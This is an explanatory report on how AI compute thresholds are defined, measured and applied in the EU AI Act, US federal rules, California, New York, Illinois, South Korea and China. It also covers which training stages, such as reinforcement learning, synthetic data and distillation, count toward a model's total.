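# Agreeing on compute metrics and thresholds for AI across jurisdictions with different rules

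## Operations, operations per second and the two kinds of rule

A compute threshold is an amount or rate of computation above which a rule applies. Governments use such thresholds to identify AI models whose developers owe extra duties and chips that exporters may not sell abroad without permission. Computation appeals to regulators partly because it is a plain number. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, roughly tracks what the model can do. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. They still call it a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely.

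Two governments can regulate "frontier AI" by compute and still cover different models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, falls between the two thresholds. xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, is above both. In China, an early draft of an Artificial Intelligence Law, which Heim and Koessler cite, made training compute one of several criteria for "critical AI". The US federal government has moved away from compute as a test for models. An executive order of June 2026 identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber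 capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Rules on chips raise the same difficulty, though they use different units. American export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A country that considered only speed could restrict different chips, even if both governments said they were controlling "advanced" ones.

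### Totals and rates

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. Netlib's *Terms*, a glossary from an archive of mathematical software, follows that convention and counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is looser: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Under it, a division would presumably count once, and storing a number might count too. The difference matters little in practice, because training consists overwhelmingly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

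FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. A chip running at a constant 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and about 3.2 × 10^22 in a year. It would need 10^10 seconds, or some 317 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would need under twelve days. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that peak for a week.

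The usual abbreviations blur this distinction. "FLOPs" with a small s is meant as a plural and "FLOPS" with a capital as a rate, but many writers use either for both. Some law firms have also confused the two. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes training compute as the cumulative number of operations "per second", and Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* makes the same mistake with a lower European threshold of 10^23. The Act's measure is clearly a total, since the European Commission's *Article 51* refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. As a rate, 10^25 would require a machine with ten billion of the chips in the example above. Engineers also use a confusing unit, the petaflop/s-day, which looks like a rate but is a total, equal to the 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP that a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in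 a day.

Thresholds are set as powers of ten because training runs vary enormously in size. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion, and each step in the exponent multiplies by ten. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, noted that very few American companies had then spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it expected. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of large models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. The release dates fit this fairly well. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^25 was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the first above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025.

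### Stages of training, chips and number formats

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text from a vast body of data. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference is running a model to produce output, such as an answer to a user. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to produce the attempts that are scored. Developers also use inference to create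 synthetic data, text that one model generates for another to train on. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and argued for counting only pretraining. Their figure predates the large reinforcement-learning runs used to train today's reasoning models.

The work runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Epoch AI catalogues more than 170 of them. A cluster is many accelerators wired together to share one job. A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and its variant BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits usually mean more operations per second and less precision. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the H100's peak in BF16 from its parts. The chip has 528 matrix units, each performing 1,024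 operations per tick of a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s, close to the 10^15 of the example. In FP32, on the chip's general-purpose circuits, the rating is 66.9 trillion. Nvidia also quotes double the BF16 figure for calculations in which two of every four values are zero, although the chip does no extra arithmetic in that case. The H100's quoted speeds therefore differ by a factor of about thirty, and if a threshold in FLOP/s doesn't specify a format, people can dispute which speed to use.

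### Rules about models and rules about machines

Some rules depend on how much computation went into a model, and others on what a chip or cluster can do, however its owner uses it. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained both kinds. It required developers to report on any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. It also required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

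A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would hold about 101,000 H100s by Lockwood's BF16 figure, or half as many by Nvidia's figure, which is twice as high. The order did not specify which figure an owner should use.

Neither rule can replace the other. A cluster running at a tenth of the threshold speed would have been exempt from the cluster rule, yet it could train a model with more than 10^26 operations in under four months at full speed, or in about a year at more realistic speeds. A cluster well above the threshold might only run inference for customers and never train a model. Heim and Koessler note in a footnote that the cluster rule attached to "the mere possession of computing infrastructure", which can be used for deployment as well as training.

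The two kinds of rule also apply at different times. A regulator can apply a hardware rule when someone buys or builds the machines, before anyone has decided what to run on them. A model rule needs a training run, or at least a plan for one, and it concerns a file that its owner can copy and move across a border in hours. Export controls are hardware rules that apply to individual chips, so a regulator can't tell from them how many chips a buyer will gather or how long the chips will run. Other properties of a chip matter besides its speed, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 report by Jason Li that compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

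A rule can combine the two tests. Another part of the 2023 order, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A developer that used a slower cluster for longer would have fallen outside that provision, however large the model.

### Four separate questions

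A rule that applies to models above 10^26 FLOP involves at least four decisions: what to count, how to measure it, where to set the threshold, and what follows from crossing it. States can agree on one of these and differ on the rest.

The 2023 order and California's law both count integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. If a developer did much of its training in an integer format, that work would count in California but, on the wording of the Act, not in the EU. Which stages of training count matters more. Suppose two states both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a model takes 9 × 10^25 in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 in post-training. A state that adds the two gets 1.1 × 10^26 and covers the model, while a state that counts only pretraining does not. The problem grows when the aim is to limit all of a company's AI work rather than a single model.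 Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that AI companies use to make models more capable, and conclude that any such limit needs a standard definition of which uses count. They prefer a narrow definition to the simplest option, which is to count everything a company does, partly because the narrow one lets companies use the remaining compute on safety.

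Jurisdictions that agree on what to count can still measure it differently. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes two methods. A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines and how long they ran, and a parameter-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, but thought the details were not critical while training runs were growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but much less so for one close to it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations and named another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

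Setting a compute threshold is a policy judgement about how many developers to burden and how many risky models to miss. Countries can measure compute the same way and still set different thresholds, just as they can all measure speed in kilometres per hour and post different limits. A threshold can also change while the metric stays the same. For example, Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

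The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. In the EU, it creates a rebuttable presumption, which the developer may contest with evidence, and brings duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The 2023 American order and California's law both use 10^26, but the order required reports to the federal government, while California's law adds a test of annual revenue above $500 million to define a class of "large" developers. For a chip, the seller may need an export licence. Most of the visible disagreement between the EU and California is therefore about thresholds and duties, and both could keep their own if they adopted a common way of counting.

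### Reading another state's figures

A common count matters more because no single government can see all the large training runs. The models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 in mid-2025 included, besides the American ones, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra from China, two models from Mistral in France and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The 2023 order was meant to give Washington more information by having American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Such a rule covers foreign developers that rent American servers, but not those that train on their own chips in their own data centres.

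A government has to rely on figures from others, or on its own estimates, for whatever it cannot observe. A total from Beijing is useful in Washington, or the reverse, only if the reader knows which operations and stages it includes and how the developer arrived at it. The same is true of a total that a company gives its regulator. AI companies mostly keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and readers of a published figure still need to know what it includes. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It took a separate clarification on social media, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), to establish that the figure included reinforcement learning.

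## What each jurisdiction's training-compute threshold covers and requires

The EU, California and South Korea all have training-compute thresholds in force as of December 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had a reporting threshold for less than fifteen months and dropped a second rule, an export control, just before companies had to comply with it.

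| Rule | Threshold | Who is covered | What follows | Ways out or in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Anyone who places the model on the EU market | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
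| EU, general-purpose | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, images or video | As above | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Indicative only, in both directions | As above |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Companies developing such models | Report to the Commerce Department | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
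| US reporting rule, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | US companies and persons | Quarterly reports | None | Proposed only |
| US control on model weights | 10^26 operations | Exporters of unpublished weights | Export licence | Published weights, weaker models, many allied companies | Dropped May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report incidents | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
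| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | None | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Similar, with outside audits | None | From 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more | AI businesses | Manage risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Further conditions on technology and risk | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

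### The European presumption

The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the test. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

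A developer should estimate the model's total before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must still monitor the total, because later training could take the model over the threshold.

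The developer can contest the presumption in the same notice, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is well behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, since it considers that a capable model still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. Contesting the presumption doesn't suspend the developer's duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and end only when the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

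The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and it also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Rebutting the presumption should therefore get easier as the frontier advances, even though the threshold in the Act has not changed. For example, a developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many business users it has in the EU. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

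A second, much lower figure of 10^23, set in the guidelines rather than the Act, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 is. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need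 for a representative, unless they pose systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. So if the developer in this example keeps its compute secret, customers who can't estimate it can do only a third as much training before the duties begin. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large for now.

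The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request that a model be changed or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 both came out before the cut-off, so the extension matters for some of the best-known models above 10^25.

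### The American federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The Commerce Department was to replace the 10^26 figure with its own technical conditions. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, out of concern that a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

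In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the minimum networking speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Owners would have to calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which ruled out the doubled figure that Nvidia quotes for its chips. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

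A week before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a much stronger rule into effect. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer had not published its weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The preamble also describes the threshold as 10^26 "or more", which would matter only for a model at exactly that figure.) For most of the world, the bureau would refuse licences by default. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions, though not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

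The rule also covered models trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to American export controls. A company in the Gulf that trained a model on Nvidia chips could have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a neighbouring country. The new controls did not apply to using a model over the internet, since the customer never receives the weights.

The bureau chose 10^26 because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. For the same reason, published weights needed no licence, and neither did a closed model less capable than the best published one, since anyone could download similar capabilities. This second exception was somewhat like the EU's rebuttal, in that a developer above the threshold could avoid the control if its model was weak, but an exporter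 could make that judgement itself without first persuading an official. Companies that trained a published model further and kept the result private could also add 2 × 10^25 operations without a licence, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model if that was more.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so the licence requirement for model weights never took practical effect.

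No general compute threshold for models has replaced these rules at federal level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The order covers models according to their cyber capabilities. The government can evidently still restrict a model without setting a compute threshold. CSIS also describes an export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two named models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

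### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (*California SB 53*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer".

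Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also respect whistleblower protections.

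A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that skipped its report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under that provision. SB 53 covers companies below the revenue threshold as well as those above it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the statute has been in force since 1 January 2026. CSIS instead describes it as covering only companies above the threshold and as applying from January 2027.

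Unlike the EU, California does not let developers rebut a model's classification. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs badly. Officials also cannot apply the definition to a model below the threshold that turns out to be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk, but left that problem to future legislation. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

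New York's original RAISE Act, in a version published by the New York State Senate, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models that a developer made from one of these by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost test and the distillation provision and repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer almost word for word.

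New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will administer the law from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

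Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed a third such law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the safety framework for large developers become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will offer them nationwide. That holds for the threshold and the revenue test but less so for the duties, since a company that satisfies California's law could still miss New York's deadline or lack the audit that Illinois requires.

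California and New York also show how governments can reduce duplicate work without writing identical laws. Each state's office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state one. Neither provision covers foreign rules, so reporting an incident to the EU would not satisfy California's requirement. The state laws may not last, because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI legislation.

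### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the training-compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without the legislature having to amend the Act. Article 32 applies to AI systems, whereas the American and European thresholds apply to models. A company responsible for a system at or above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

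As the government has described the decree, these duties apply only to systems that meet the compute threshold, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer could therefore dispute whether the South Korean law covers its system, as it could under the EU's rules, whereas in California compute alone determines coverage. The penalties are also milder. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

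China appears to have no training-compute threshold in binding law. The draft AI law that listed compute among several criteria has not become a statute. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, however large it is. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of the size of the training run. A Chinese company with a public chatbot trained on 10^22 FLOP can therefore have duties under the Measures even though its model is below every threshold in the table.

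Britain has no statutory threshold either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a British code of practice for frontier AI as still emerging and without statutory force.

### Three models under the same rules

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains three language models, keeps their weights private and now releases all three worldwide. The first took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the second 3 × 10^25 and the third 2 × 10^26.

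| Rule | 5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | The same, plus notification and the systemic-risk duties, unless rebutted | As for 3 × 10^25 |
| California | None | None | Release report, safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York and Illinois, once fully in force | None | None | Similar to California, plus audits in Illinois |
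| South Korea | None based on compute | None based on compute | Risk management and reports to the ministry, if the other conditions are met |
| China | None based on compute | None based on compute | None based on compute |
| US order of 2023, before revocation | None | None | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| US control on weights, had it applied | None | None | Licence to export the weights, with exceptions |

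The jurisdictions differ most in the middle column, where at 3 × 10^25 the company has the full set of European duties and no compute-based duty anywhere else. Many of today's leading models may be in this position, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26. CSIS found only three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's public data as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Crossing 10^26 adds no duties in Europe, because the Act has no higher tier.

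The results also depend on a model's training data and what it can generate. If the first model had been trained mainly on protein sequences and could not produce language, the 2023 American order would have required a report, because 5 × 10^24 is 50 times the order's threshold for biological models. In the EU, the same model would not count as general-purpose, because that requires generating language, images or video. The American rule would therefore have been stricter for this model, even though its main threshold was ten times Europe's.

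Publishing the third model's weights would have exempted it from the American licence requirement. It would not change the systemic-risk duties in the EU, and California treats publication as a release that requires a report. This is because the American export rule was meant to keep valuable weights from rival states, which is pointless once anyone can download them, while the EU and California laws address harm that a model might cause, whoever has it.

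California would require a start-up with $50 million in revenue and the same 2 × 10^26-operation model to publish a basic release report and disclose incidents, but not to have a safety framework. In the EU, the start-up would have the same systemic-risk duties as Google.

The company might also keep the third model for its own staff. It would then need no export licence, because it would not be exporting anything. In California, a large developer would still have to cover internal use in its safety framework and send the state its risk summaries. In the EU, whether the rules apply depends on how the staff use the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research might not count, even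 at 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

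## Which computation counts towards a model's total

The EU AI Act sets its threshold on a cumulative total of computation but doesn't define exactly what the total includes. The closest it comes is recital 111, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, which includes computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but a recital imposes no duties of its own, and these three examples are not a complete list. Developers also run experiments that fail, train small models that help to train the main one, and test the result. Whether a model near the threshold exceeds it can depend on which of these count.

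The question mattered less when the EU drafted the Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Almost any definition gave nearly the same total. Developers have since put more computation into other stages. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 reasoning model's training budget on stages after pretraining.

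### Four definitions

In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It lists exceptions, such as evaluations and other tests that only diagnose the model, and warns that the list may change. This broad rule applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the lower figure of 10^23, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A small model can therefore have two totals. If its developer used 9 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^22 to generate private training data, the broad total would be 1.2 × 10^23, but the developer would compare only the 9 × 10^22 with the 10^23 figure.

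Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test for the 10^25 threshold, under which computation counts only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs for that model that depend on the model's current state. Ordinary pretraining meets the first condition. Training a program to play chess by having it play against itself also meets the second, because the games it generates depend on how well it plays at that moment. Generating textbook exercises with another model meets neither, since any developer could train on the exercises.

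The paper applies the test to Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI trained to give answers people prefer. AllenAI collected answers from several models, had a strong model grade them, and paired good answers with bad ones. It then calculated how likely a frozen copy of its own model was to produce each answer, and trained on the results. Under the test, computing the likelihoods counts because they are useful only for this model, but generating the answers and grades doesn't, because other developers could reuse them. This training and the likelihood calculations together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training.

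The JRC study includes a practical-significance exception, under which developers need not track activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The study sets the limit at 20% because the two usual methods of estimating a total still differ by about that much after averaging. It also notes that thresholds are set a factor of ten apart, so small omissions rarely matter.

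The exception can matter near a threshold, though. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but reinforcement learning makes up only 19% of it. A developer that used the exception to leave it out would report 8.5 × 10^24. The reported total could therefore omit the stage that gives a reasoning model much of its ability. The proposal would let the regulator demand a full count because post-training can have large effects even when it uses little compute.

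Under California's SB 53, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and upgrades it twice, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time, the model therefore crosses the law's threshold of 10^26 at the second upgrade. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used that much computation itself or intends to. A start-up that uses little computation to fine-tune another company's very large model therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

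The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, had already published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in May 2024. The brief recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and accepting any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. It doesn't discuss synthetic data or reinforcement learning separately. Erben and colleagues used the brief as a starting point but thought it needed additions to cover a cumulative total.

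### Reinforcement learning

None of the four definitions excludes reinforcement learning, but it is hard to decide which parts of it belong in the total. Generating and scoring the model's attempts can take far more computation than the parameter updates that follow, yet only those updates change the model directly.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move during training and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99.8% of the total. The search counts under their test because the positions it produced depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different program. It would also count under the Commission's rule, if that rule applied to Go programs, because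 the program learned from it. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning. The most natural reading includes generating the attempts a model learns from, though the law doesn't make this explicit.

Developers often train a separate reward model to do the scoring. The European Commission excludes the computation used to train it but not the computation used to run it, which therefore seems to count under the general rule. If the reward model stays fixed, the JRC study would also count only the computation used to run it. If two models improve each other during training, as when one generates images and the other learns to spot fakes, the study would count the training of both.

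Erben and colleagues advise against exempting reinforcement learning that makes a model safer, though a government might want to do so to avoid discouraging it. They argue that safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and that it is often hard to tell safety work from capability work. An exemption would also give developers a reason to describe as much of their training as possible as safety work.

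### Synthetic data

The clearest disagreement is over whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data with another model. Training on the data always counts. Generating it can take a great deal of computation when the developer keeps only the best examples.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data whenever the data could be reused. They compare synthetic data to text written by people, which takes no computation to produce and which developers can store, sell and use for many models. They also doubt that anyone could count this computation reliably. One developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, while another generates a hundred to get similar quality, so the number of examples in a dataset is a poor guide to the computation used to make it. UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers for preference training,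 came from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them haven't disclosed their compute. An outside auditor might not be able to tell which parts of a dataset a model generated. They also think a developer that makes its own data shouldn't be treated differently from one that buys it.

Recital 111 supports the opposite view, as the authors acknowledge, and the European Commission followed the recital even though it had taken advice from the JRC's pool of experts. Under the annex, developers must count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including examples they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

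The annex makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet, but less for one that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used. As the annex is worded, such a company could publish its dataset and subtract that compute from its total. Developers can also leave out failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard, but a company that keeps even a tenth of a dataset counts the compute used to generate all of it.

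The practical objections in the JRC paper are strongest when a developer buys private data from another company. The annex has no exception for this case, so the buyer would have to count computation it had no record of, and would need figures from the seller. The objections are weaker for data that a developer generates on its own machines, because it can record how long the machines ran regardless of how many examples it rejects.

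The JRC test also treats two very similar activities differently. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to each of a million mathematics problems, and the developer trains it on the best ones. The computation counts as reinforcement learning if this happens continuously, with the improving model writing each new batch, but not if the developer generates all the solutions in advance and stores them as reusable data. The two methods could use the same number of operations and produce models of similar ability. The Commission's rule would count both, provided the stored solutions stayed private.

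### Distillation and discarded runs

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, training the student takes 6 × 10^24, and running the teacher to generate the student's private training data takes 10^24. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate that data but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the teacher's training compute was 20 times the threshold.

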